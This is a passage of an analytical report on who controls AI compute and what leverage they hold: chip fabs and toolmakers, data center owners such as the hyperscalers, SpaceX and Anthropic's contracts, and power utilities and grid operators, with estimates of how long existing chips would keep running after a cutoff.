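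The second fab is taking longer, nearly five years from the start of construction to production on the current schedule. In December 2022, TSMC (2022) said construction had started and the fab would begin making 3 nm chips in 2026. TSMC later delayed the start to 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted the chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

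Builders finished the shell of this second fab in 2025, about two years before the first chips are due. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that the equipment would start to arrive in the fourth quarter of 2026. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) explains that engineers then have to adjust the line until it consistently produces usable chips, and customers have to test their own designs on it. A government that judges its chipmaking capacity by counting new buildings will therefore overestimate how soon it can do without its old suppliers.

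TSMC expects its third Arizona fab to be in volume production by the end of the decade. It was preparing the site of the fourth in July 2026 and broke ground on the fifth on December 4, without giving a production date. Packaging is further behind. GeekRadar reports that TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026, so an accelerator with a processor from Phoenix still has to be packaged elsewhere.

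TSMC's budget has grown to $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce expects this to pay for 12 fabs and packaging plants, or about $22 billion each (*Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*, 2026). In 2022 TSMC budgeted about $40 billion for the first two fabs, or about $20 billion each, so the average has hardly changed.

Other regions are less far along. SemiMedia notes that Japan and the European Union are also trying to expand local production. Rapidus, a Japanese company with state backing, started a pilot line for 2 nm chips in 2025 and planned volume production for 2027. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, Germany, is building a fab for older kinds of chips, which could not replace those in AI accelerators.

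### Buyers who want their own fab

Large buyers of chips could also build their own fabs. Google and Amazon already design some of their own accelerators, which frees them from Nvidia, but they still need a foundry to make the chips. SpaceX, which develops AI models as well as rockets, and the carmaker Tesla are both run by Elon Musk and are going further with a joint project in Texas called Terafab.

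SpaceX and Tesla plan to spend an initial $16.8 billion on a site with more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). They aim to produce enough chips each year to draw a terawatt of power, roughly twice the average electricity use of the United States. Musk hopes for volume production by the third quarter of 2028 but put "big error bars" on the date, according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026).

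The project is already running late. *Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla To Weigh Intel As Backup Chipmaker* (Prior, 2026) reports that an ASML machine due at the Austin test site by the end of 2026 will arrive in early 2027 because the test line is not ready for it. Musk wants a first test chip by May or June 2027 and has said the total cost could eventually pass $100 billion. Intel joined in April 2026, so reaching volume production by the third quarter of 2028 would take under two and a half years from then, about half as long as TSMC is taking with its second Arizona fab.

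Even if Terafab succeeds, its owners will depend on other companies. The machine they are waiting for comes from ASML. Intel has reaffirmed a deal to provide its 14A manufacturing process, according to *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* (Shilov, 2026). Tesla has also discussed having Intel make its AI chips in Intel's own fabs if Terafab falls further behind. A buyer with its own fab no longer has to bargain with TSMC over processors, but it has to bargain with the toolmakers itself.

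### Prices and queues

Chipmakers were in a strong position to raise prices in 2026. In July, AI demand exceeded the supply of processors, memory and packaging (Li, 2026, *Weekly news roundup*), and TSMC's 3 nm and 5/4 nm lines were full. TSMC raised its wafer prices by more than 5 percent, Zeng reports. Samsung also charged more for its advanced processes. The increases spread to foundries that make simpler chips, according to TrendForce's *1Q26 Revenue Ranking among Top 10 Global Foundries* (2026). Among Taiwanese foundries, Vanguard announced two increases in the first half of the year, and PSMC planned a second round for all its customers.

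For a company with full production lines and few rivals, 5 percent is a small price increase. Buyers who are short of chips would probably pay far more. TSMC appears to be charging less than it could, perhaps because low prices discourage rival supply, as Clayton and colleagues argue. Terafab suggests that this has only partly worked.

When a seller keeps its price below what buyers would pay, it has to choose which buyers to supply. That choice can be more useful leverage than the price. A foundry that gives one AI company 10,000 extra wafers and makes another wait six months may decide which of them leads the industry, without charging either more. Customers can protect themselves by committing early. For example, Renesas, a Japanese chip company, was negotiating a long-term agreement with Vanguard in 2026.

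TSMC also depends on its customers. Its AI orders come largely from a few companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and its customers' demands changed the schedule of an Arizona fab. Its capital spending could reach $64 billion in 2026 (James 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). That is about 40 percent of its annual revenue at the second-quarter rate. Like Klein and colleagues' printing press, a leading-edge fab cannot move and has few other possible customers. If Nvidia stopped ordering, TSMC would have trouble recovering what it spent.

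TSMC names ASML, Applied Materials, ASM, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron among its long-time equipment suppliers. Each of them needs chipmakers who can afford new equipment, and none would gain from a long stoppage at TSMC. Memory makers and Nvidia depend on each other in much the same way, because an accelerator needs both memory and a processor.

Governments also restrict all of these companies. They use export licenses to decide which foreign customers a chipmaker or toolmaker may supply, and they can influence where it builds. The U.S. Department of Commerce presents TSMC's latest $100 billion for Arizona as a result of the trade and investment deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026. A foundry that tried to dictate terms to the whole economy would need at least two governments to allow it.

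### What happens when deliveries stop?

If every fab refused to supply more accelerators, the stock of computing power would stop growing and operators could not replace chips that fail. But the refusal alone would not switch off the chips already in data centers.

How much time that gives the operators depends on how long chips last and how old they are when deliveries stop. Suppose that deliveries have been doubling every year and that each chip works for exactly L years. The share of the stock still running t years after the last delivery is then

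(1 − 2^−(L − t)) / (1 − 2^−L)

When deliveries double every year, about half of all working chips are less than a year old. After a cutoff, about half would therefore still be running a year before the newest ones reach the end of their lives. The table sets the stock of working chips on the day of the cutoff at 100 and compares what is left with the stock operators would have had if deliveries had kept doubling.

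| Years after the last delivery | Stock without a cutoff | Left if chips last 3 years | Left if chips last 5 years | Left if chips last 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 86 | 97 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 57 | 90 | 99 |
| 3 | 800 | 0 | 77 | 97 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 0 | 52 | 94 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 88 |

The yearly doubling is an assumption. Akimitsu cites a faster doubling, about every six months, but that figure measures the computing power developers use to train AI models, not the total stock of chips. Real chips also fail at different ages, so the decline would be more gradual than the table suggests, and some chips would last years longer than others.

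Evidence on chip lifetimes is thin. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* notes that AI accelerators depreciate quickly as more efficient ones replace them, unlike optical fiber, which stayed useful long after the telecommunications boom of the 1990s. In their 2025 accounts, the largest cloud companies generally spread the cost of their servers over five to six years. On that basis, about half the stock of chips would still be running four to five years after the supply of new ones stopped completely.

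That may well be too low. Accounting lifetimes partly reflect when a newer chip would make better use of the space and electricity. In a cutoff there would be no newer chips, so operators would keep the old ones until they broke. They could also take spare parts from failed machines and save the remaining capacity for essential work. But chips that run at full power day and night may wear out before their accounting lifetimes end. With a three-year life, the stock would fall by nearly half in two years.

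TSMC takes about four or five years to build a fab. If the existing fabs refused to supply an AI-run economy, someone who started building on the first day could have a new fab running while perhaps half of the old chips still worked, provided the toolmakers were willing to sell. If the toolmakers also refused, the new fab would have no EUV machines, and the time before the old chips failed would be of little help.

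The cutoff would still hurt operators long before anything stopped running. With a five-year chip life, operators would have 97 percent of their original computing power after one year, but less than half of what they had planned. After four years, they would have about 3 percent of the planned amount. In Restrepo's model, where output grows in step with compute, growth would end almost at once. AI companies that are racing each other might make large concessions to avoid even a few months without new chips. Fab owners therefore have strong leverage over anyone who wants to expand, but much less over an operator who only wants to keep running existing capacity.

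Fab owners might have a more immediate threat over a mature AI-run economy than over today's AI industry, because a mature economy would grow more slowly. When deliveries are the same every year, the stock has equal numbers of chips of every age. If chips last five years, a fifth of the stock would fail in each year of a cutoff, and half would be gone after two and a half years rather than the four it would take with fast growth.

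A refusal by ASML would take longer still to have its full effect. If ASML stopped selling machines but the existing ones kept working, fabs could continue to deliver chips at roughly the current rate. Under the same assumptions as before, with a five-year chip life, the total stock of chips would grow for another five years, to about 3.6 times its present size, and then level off. ASML could apply pressure sooner by withholding spare parts and service from the EUV machines already in the fabs, which need regular maintenance to keep printing.

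## Can data center owners refuse the AI companies that rent from them?

A data center owner can stop a tenant's AI systems in minutes by cutting off the power, the network or the tenant's accounts, while a fab owner who stops deliveries has to wait years for the old chips to fail. In January 2021, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending its hosting. A federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler stayed offline for about a month until it found another host.

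This threat applies only to the chips in the owner's buildings. Its strength depends on how many of the world's chips one owner holds and whether the tenant can run its systems elsewhere.

### Who owns the chips?

The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It measures computing power in H100 equivalents, so a chip that does twice as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google held about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of those came from TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself. All Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent of the world total.

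Elsewhere, Epoch AI put the five companies' share at about two-thirds. The lower figure likely comes from an error that Epoch AI (2026) corrected on April 15, 2026. Epoch had in effect counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", which made the world total about 5 percent too large. An error of that size would lower a 71 percent share to about 68 percent.

No public register lists who owns AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. It uses chipmakers' revenue and typical prices to estimate how many chips they sold, then divides Nvidia's chips among the buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Analysts have estimated how that half splits by company, and Epoch checks the split against what each company spends on equipment. For example, analysts put Meta at about 11 percent of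 Nvidia's data center sales in 2024. At the same share in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing budget. Epoch considered that unlikely, so it raised the figure to about 13 percent. Epoch counts Google and Amazon as the owners of all the chips they each design.

Epoch cannot say exactly who owns roughly a quarter of Nvidia's chips. It thinks smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents to mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running.

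Epoch AI also assigns ownership informally. It lists the AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, as the owner of some data centers that outside investors partly own, and it notes that a company may have pledged its chips as collateral for a loan. A co-owner or lender might object if the listed owner wanted to turn away paying tenants.

### Who uses them?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents.

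| Developer | Estimate | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

Cloud companies own nearly all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's computing power is fairly solid. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted that into a number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave almost the same result, 1.64 million chips. The estimate for Anthropic is less reliable because it comes mainly from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for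 its own investors.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing power in operation, and all five developers together used less than half. Much of the rest probably ran smaller developers' models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

Google owns a quarter of the world's AI computing power but can withhold from tenants only the part it rents to them. Only about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, and part of that runs Google's own models for business customers. Meta has no cloud business, so it has no tenants to refuse.

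Landlords may come to depend more on their largest tenants. In a simple illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their use every year, while the world's stock triples. They would use 40 percent of the total after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. A landlord that evicted either company would then have trouble finding another tenant to fill the space.

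### What does it take to move?

To move to another data center, an AI company needs a copy of its model, software that works on the chips there, and enough available chips. The copy is easy to get, since a model is a set of files and a careful company stores it in more than one place. Adapting the software takes longer, because code written for Nvidia's chips needs a lot of rework before it runs well on Google's or Amazon's.

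Anthropic has already built software that assigns its jobs to four families of chips across its cloud providers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). In its prospectus, the document it published before selling shares to the public, Anthropic says the software took years of investment and reduces its dependence on any one supplier.

Idle chips are harder to find. Demand for AI output was growing much faster than supply in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30 percent that year. A single site can also hold a large part of a tenant's computing power. Epoch estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had the computing power of about 470,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025. That was about 40 percent of the computing power Anthropic used, and other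 data center owners probably did not have that much idle.

An AI company that loses one data center owner can still choose which work to give up. Suppose a company rents 50 units of computing power from one owner, 30 from another and 20 from a third. It uses 40 of the 100 units to serve customers and 60 for research. If the largest owner cuts it off, the company can still serve every customer by reducing research from 60 units to 10. Like this company, Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on research and future models, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

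A sudden cutoff would therefore hurt Anthropic's ability to compete in building better models more than it would hurt the services Anthropic already runs. Tenants might have less protection in a mature AI-run economy, because if nearly all computing power went to essential work, they would have little research to cut.

### What holds a landlord back?

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026 and later amended, shows what it has promised the data center owners it rents from. The minimum payments below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and most of the terms come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The yearly averages spread each minimum evenly over the contract.

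| Landlord | Commitment | Until | Per year | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | about $17 billion | if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | about $11 billion | if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | about $7 billion | if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
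| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | about $37 billion at full delivery | on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft these minimums even if it uses less capacity than it expected. The minimums protect a data center owner if Anthropic wants to leave, but not if the owner refuses service, because Anthropic pays only as the owner delivers the capacity. Anthropic could also treat an unjustified shutdown as a serious breach and cancel the rest of the contract. By refusing service, Google would risk up to $121.3 billion.

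Google and Amazon would lose in other ways too. Both own shares in Anthropic and use its models. If a landlord's sales, maintenance and accounting ran on a tenant's AI, as they might in an AI-run economy, evicting the tenant could halt part of the landlord's business.

Smaller cloud companies, often called neoclouds, are even less able to refuse, because they tend to borrow against their tenants' promises to pay. By June 30, 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Global Data Center Hub (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that these commitments let other companies finance the capacity. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, received 45 percent of its revenue in early 2026 from one customer, almost certainly Microsoft. If it refused that customer, it would lose nearly half its revenue and still have to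 pay its debts.

A data center owner can put pressure on an AI company without switching anything off. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop competing models, and Anthropic warns investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs." They might keep the newest chips for their own developers or deliver a customer's capacity late. They could also decline to renew a contract, although Anthropic would have until the 2030s to prepare.

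Some data center owners also lend to and invest in the AI companies that rent from them, which gives them another form of leverage. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more in financing, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion and can delay some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets.

Data center owners would have more leverage over Anthropic if its sales fell. Many of its customers can leave with little or no notice, as Kahn points out, while most of its computing bills are fixed. If a tenant stops paying, the owner can usually suspend service lawfully.

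Competition law offers tenants some protection. American companies can normally choose their customers, but courts have occasionally ruled against a dominant company that stopped dealing with a rival in order to shut it out. European law puts stricter duties on dominant companies. An evicted tenant would first have to show that its landlord was dominant, which is difficult when several large cloud providers compete.

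### From cloud contracts to leased chips

AI companies are also trying to depend less on data center owners that compete with them. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside partners find the land, power and buildings and run the sites, while Anthropic leases the chips. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years.

Anthropic would still own very little. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. But the leases are more secure than a contract the landlord can end at short notice. Neither side can cancel the leases arranged with Broadcom, a chip designer, unless the other defaults, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

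The arrangement also divides the landlord's role. A cloud company provides the chips, building and electricity together, whereas a leased site may depend on several companies. Any of them could interrupt work at that site, but none could redirect all of Anthropic's work to its own competing model.

### A contract that either side can end

The deal between SpaceX and Anthropic is a good test of which side needs the other more. SpaceX competes with Anthropic through xAI, but it also rents out data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term.

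The two companies have since expanded the deal, and payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026. They also agreed to wait longer before either can give notice to leave. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculates that the earliest date for notice moved from about August 2026 to January 2027. The first of the two current agreements could end in early April 2027 and the second at the end of May.

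SpaceX has a lot to lose by refusing Anthropic, which brought in 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). SpaceX's next-largest customer, probably a group of US government agencies, brought in 16.6 percent, according to *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光* (杨). SpaceX's AI business also made its first profit that quarter.

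Anthropic has at least as much at stake. Its payments to SpaceX came to about $5.0 billion in the quarter, and its total bill for computing and infrastructure was $9.9 billion, according to figures in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX therefore seems to account for about half of Anthropic's spending on computing. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing capacity is probably smaller, since Anthropic says that it pays significantly more for short-term computing than for long-term computing.

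PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. That was two to four months' rent at the original $1.25 billion a month. If the cost has risen in line with the rent, it would now be about $7 billion to $12 billion. Anthropic has quarterly revenue of $17 billion, so it could probably survive that if it could find chips elsewhere.

Finding them in the first half of 2027 would be difficult. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either carry termination rights or depend on conditions, such as a supplier raising money or getting permits. Cape Fear Advisors notes that nearly all of that money falls due after September 2027. Much of the capacity may therefore arrive months after SpaceX is free to leave.

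SpaceX could more easily refuse a tenant. It could use the vacated chips for its own models or rent them to other customers, and Google already rents from it. Few customers could pay $3.1 billion a month on their own, but while chips are scarce, SpaceX could divide the capacity among several.

Anthropic therefore seems to depend on SpaceX more than SpaceX depends on it in early 2027. That should change as Anthropic's long-term capacity opens, because it plans to replace its expensive short-term computing. SpaceX could then lose a third of its revenue. Delays to the new capacity would prolong SpaceX's advantage. Musk said in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies with little revenue outside AI data centers, and Anthropic is counting on some of those companies for new capacity.

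The notice period also weakens SpaceX's threat. A shutdown would physically take minutes, but SpaceX has to give Anthropic 90 days' notice unless it breaks the contract. Anthropic could use those 90 days to move its work elsewhere, starting with the most important.

### Could five owners act as one?

The hyperscalers' 71 percent would count as a single share only if they refused service together. Google has about 25 percent of the world's AI computing power and Meta about 10 percent, which leaves about 36 percent for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The HHI for chip ownership is between roughly 1,150 and 1,600, depending on how those three divide their share, which is below the 1,800 threshold for high concentration.

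The controlled-share formula, with an elasticity of 2, implies that the cost of computing would rise by about a third if Google withdrew its chips. If all five companies withdrew theirs, the cost would be 3.4 times as high, but it would be only 1.9 times as high if Google kept its chips available while the other four withdrew.

For the five to refuse together, each would have to value the joint refusal more than the business it could win by breaking the agreement. Each would also need a way to check that the others were keeping it. The owners of the remaining 29 percent would have to join in or have too few spare chips to matter.

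American courts may also treat an agreement among competitors to cut off a customer as an illegal group boycott. All five companies are under US jurisdiction, so a government order could remove that obstacle and force reluctant ones to take part.

The companies would also have to leave their chips idle, which may be the hardest condition to meet. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all develop their own AI models. If one of them evicted a tenant, it would have a strong reason to run its own AI on the same chips and offer it to the tenant's customers. The eviction might ruin the tenant, but much of the work would continue under the landlord's control.

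## Do power companies and grid operators hold the strongest lever, or are data centers leaving the grid?

After a data center owner evicts a tenant, someone else can still use the chips, but nobody can use them without electricity. Backup generators usually have enough fuel for a day or two, so whoever controls a data center's power could shut the center down within days.

American power companies have little freedom to refuse customers. Their leverage comes mostly from how long they take to connect new ones. AI companies have responded by building their own power plants, which free them from the utility but require turbines, fuel and permits that other people control.

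### From the power plant to the data center

Electricity travels from power plants over high-voltage transmission lines to a substation near the data center. A local utility usually owns the lines, and in most states it sells the electricity too. In much of the country, a grid operator decides which plants run from minute to minute, but it owns no plants or lines. PJM does this for all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, and ERCOT does it for most of Texas. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, while the states regulate sales to final customers such as data centers.

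A developer who wants a grid connection applies to the utility. Engineers then carry out an interconnection study to determine whether the existing lines and transformers can carry the extra load and what the utility would have to add. A large-load tariff usually sets the price. Pomerantz (2026), in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, describes this tariff as a standard set of rules for what data centers pay for electricity and the infrastructure they require. The developer also needs land-use approval from local officials and, for most on-site generators, an air permit.

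| Step | Who decides | How they can delay or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Buying electricity | Plant owners, or the utility that buys from them | Independent plant owners can turn down a long-term contract |
| Transmission | The utility that owns the lines | It can take years to build new lines and substations |
| Interconnection study | The utility, often with the grid operator | They can make applicants wait and require upgrades first |
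| Large-load tariff | The state utility commission | It can reject the terms or demand larger deposits |
| Permits | City, county and state officials | They can refuse, and courts can suspend the process |

### Two separate waits

New power plants and new data centers wait in separate queues to connect to the grid. Akimitsu puts the wait for power plants at about five years. According to FERC (2026), every application in PJM from October 2021 onward goes into the first cycle of a new study process, so by early 2026 the oldest were more than four years old. An applicant that misses a cycle loses more time. The nuclear company Oklo expected to lose at least 18 months on a 750 MW project in Virginia (Howland, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project to PJM’s interconnection study*, 2026). PJM now has a faster track, but it takes at most ten large projects a year (Troutman Energy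 Report, *FERC Approves PJM’s Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track*, 2026).

Rabobank's *The sprint data centers are building a parallel energy system* estimates that data centers wait 36 to 84 months for a grid connection. Construction takes only 12 to 24 months, so a finished building could stand idle for one to six years. The 84-month figure is probably a worst case, because Pomerantz takes the seven-year wait from a 2024 Bloomberg report about Virginia, which has an unusually dense cluster of data centers.

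The study accounts for only part of the delay. Some grid operators take about nine months to complete it, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, and FERC said in June 2026 that 60 to 90 days should be enough. Meeting that target would cut six or seven months from a wait of several years. Much of the remaining time goes into building lines and substations and finding enough generation.

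Data centers also have to wait for new power plants, which face delays of their own. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites a PJM forecast that peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 GW of that. PJM holds auctions to pay plants to be available in a future year. Gayed's *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (2026) reports that the July 2026 auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 MW short, and that only 525 MW of the winning capacity was new. PJM has since proposed to study new plants and new large customers together in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).

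The shortage may be smaller than it looked in the summer. Developers often apply to several utilities for the same project, which inflates forecasts. In the fall, utilities in PJM's area lowered their forecasts for large customers. PJM had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 MW of new generation, but analysts at Jefferies now think it could need as little as 630 MW (Howland 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

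### What a utility may refuse

Most American utilities have a legal monopoly in their territory. In exchange, they have a duty to serve any customer who applies and pays the approved price. The state commission sets that price to cover the utility's costs and a return on its investment. A regulated utility therefore can't order a data center to turn away certain clients, or charge it whatever it would pay to avoid a shutdown.

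Grid operators can't turn customers away either. PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC, in a complaint, to rule that PJM could reject very large electricity users. RTO Insider reports that FERC denied the complaint in March 2026. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed with the monitor that PJM had no way to manage the growth, but argued against "rationing" connections.

A utility can still accept an application but schedule the connection for 2032, which for an AI company is close to a refusal. But delay is a poor bargaining tool for a utility. Unlike TSMC, which can supply one customer ahead of another, a utility generally has to treat similar applicants alike and can't openly sell priority. Waiting also costs it money, because it earns its return on the power lines and plants it builds.

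Some utilities may have more room to bargain than the rules suggest. Pomerantz, a critic of the industry, reports that Alabama Power blacked out the key terms in its data center contracts. It also proposed that new contracts take effect automatically unless regulators object within 45 days. Without seeing the terms, outsiders can't tell whether a customer accepted a worse price in exchange for better treatment.

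Independent power plant owners have no duty to serve a particular data center. In October 2026, Google agreed to buy 890 MW for 20 years from upgrades to 11 of Constellation's nuclear units, and another 2,700 MW for 15 years from its existing plants. The companies did not disclose the price, according to Gayed.

A large plant owner could in principle exploit a shortage. PJM fell short in its July auction even with all the capacity it bought, so any big owner could have made the shortage much worse by holding back. PJM's rules limit this power by requiring existing plants to take part and by capping the price, which was $325 per megawatt per day in that auction. A simulation without the cap produced a price of $554.72. At that price, plant owners would have collected about $11.6 billion more for the year for the same 138,318 MW, so regulators keep much of the value of their position from them.

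### Who loses power first in an emergency?

Grid operators have one immediate power over data centers, which is to cut their supply when the grid runs short. Texas wrote this into law in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which applies to new or expanded loads above 75 MW. Willkie's *On-Site Power for Data Centers Series Commercial Considerations and Infrastructure Costs* (2025) explains that applicants must disclose whether they have backup generators that can serve at least half their demand. In an emergency, ERCOT can order them to run those generators or use less power. The law also requires equipment that lets the utility disconnect new large customers during rolling blackouts.

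Texas has a further rule for data centers that take over the output of an existing power plant. Within 30 minutes of an order, the data center must cut its use or switch to backup, and the plant must send its full output to the grid. The state's Public Utility Commission had approved two such arrangements by May 2026, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, a study by Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

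PJM tried to go further with a plan it filed in August 2026. From June 2027, a new data center of 50 MW or more that brought no new generation would have been first in line for disconnection. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9 because it intruded on the states' authority and might have been discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC said PJM could not "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". Texas could do so because its legislature controls retail sales and most of its grid lies outside FERC's jurisdiction.

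Data centers may instead agree to interruptions in exchange for an earlier connection. In June, FERC told six grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or change them. Among other things, it wants services for customers who can reduce their use when the grid is strained, and remote disconnection equipment that the customer pays for. It had already ordered three new services in PJM for data centers that share a site with a power plant. According to Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers*, some guarantee only the capacity a customer reserves, and others provide only what the grid has available. A developer who chooses one of these services releases the utility from part of its duty to serve.

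None of this lets a grid operator hold out for concessions. It can disconnect a data center because demand exceeds supply, but not because it objects to what the data center does. These emergencies also tend to last only hours, which backup generators can cover.

Data centers can also disrupt the grid. In July 2024, about 60 of them in Northern Virginia switched to backup power at the same time after a fault on a transmission line. Around 1,500 MW of demand disappeared within seconds, and operators had to reduce generation quickly to keep the system stable.

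### The move to private power

Instead of waiting, Amazon is developing a data center on 8,000 acres in Pecos County, West Texas, next to its own gas plant. Permits for the plant allow 35 turbines and 7.65 GW, more than any gas plant now operating in the United States, according to CTV News' *Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centres*. The permitted capacity is about four times what all of OpenAI's data centers drew at the end of 2025. In neighboring Reeves County, Microsoft has signed a 20-year agreement to buy power from a 2.67 GW plant that Chevron is developing (E&E News, *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*).

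Smaller projects are already running. Vantage, a data center company in Virginia, trucked in eight gas turbines after its utility said it would have to wait many years for power. It has run entirely on them since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

Estimates of how far data centers are moving off the grid vary widely because researchers count different things. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 46 data centers that planned to generate their own power, while Holbrook and colleagues counted only binding equipment orders.

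| What the figure counts | Gigawatts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers running on their own power by the end of 2026 | about 3 | Cleanview; Holbrook and colleagues |
| Plans for 46 data centers | 56 | Cleanview |
| Binding orders for on-site equipment, September 2026 | 75 | Holbrook and colleagues |
| Proposed energy projects for planned data centers | over 130 | Rabobank |

Operating capacity is about 4 percent of what companies have ordered. The true proportion is somewhat higher, because an off-grid site needs spare generators. Holbrook and colleagues expect operating capacity to at least double every year for several years. If it exactly doubled each year, it would reach 48 GW at the end of 2030. SemiAnalysis sells its data to companies in this business and has long been optimistic about on-site power. But Pomerantz, who opposes off-grid gas, also considers the trend real, while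 expecting many of the projects to fail.

A permit is weak evidence that a project will go ahead. Holbrook and colleagues found that one proposed 560 MW plant in Texas got its air permit in less than four weeks for a $900 fee. A developer can get such a permit without a tenant, financing or a gas supply.

Many owners of these data centers also plan to join the grid later. *Amazon Acquires 8,000-Acre Texas Site for Gas-Powered Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) quotes Amazon's statement that its site is "designed to transition to grid-connected service as interconnection timelines allow". Vantage has the same plan. SemiAnalysis describes a new ERCOT process, Batch Zero, that covers sites with both their own generators and a grid connection. After such a site is connected, the private plant's owner can still fall back on it if the grid fails or the utility's terms get worse, and so has a better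 alternative to the grid than a customer who waited for a connection.

### Paying double to start sooner

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for a 1 GW off-grid data center costs about $5 billion. They estimate that selling AI output could bring in up to $100 billion per gigawatt per year, enough to cover the cost of the plant in about 20 days. This best case assumes that all the chips serve paying customers, whereas Anthropic uses most of its computing for research.

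Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* uses company disclosures that imply revenue of $9 billion to $25 billion per gigawatt per year. At that rate, the $5 billion plant would cost two and a half to seven months of revenue. Modo finds that on-site power can cost twice as much as grid power, but that the difference is only 2 to 6 percent of revenue.

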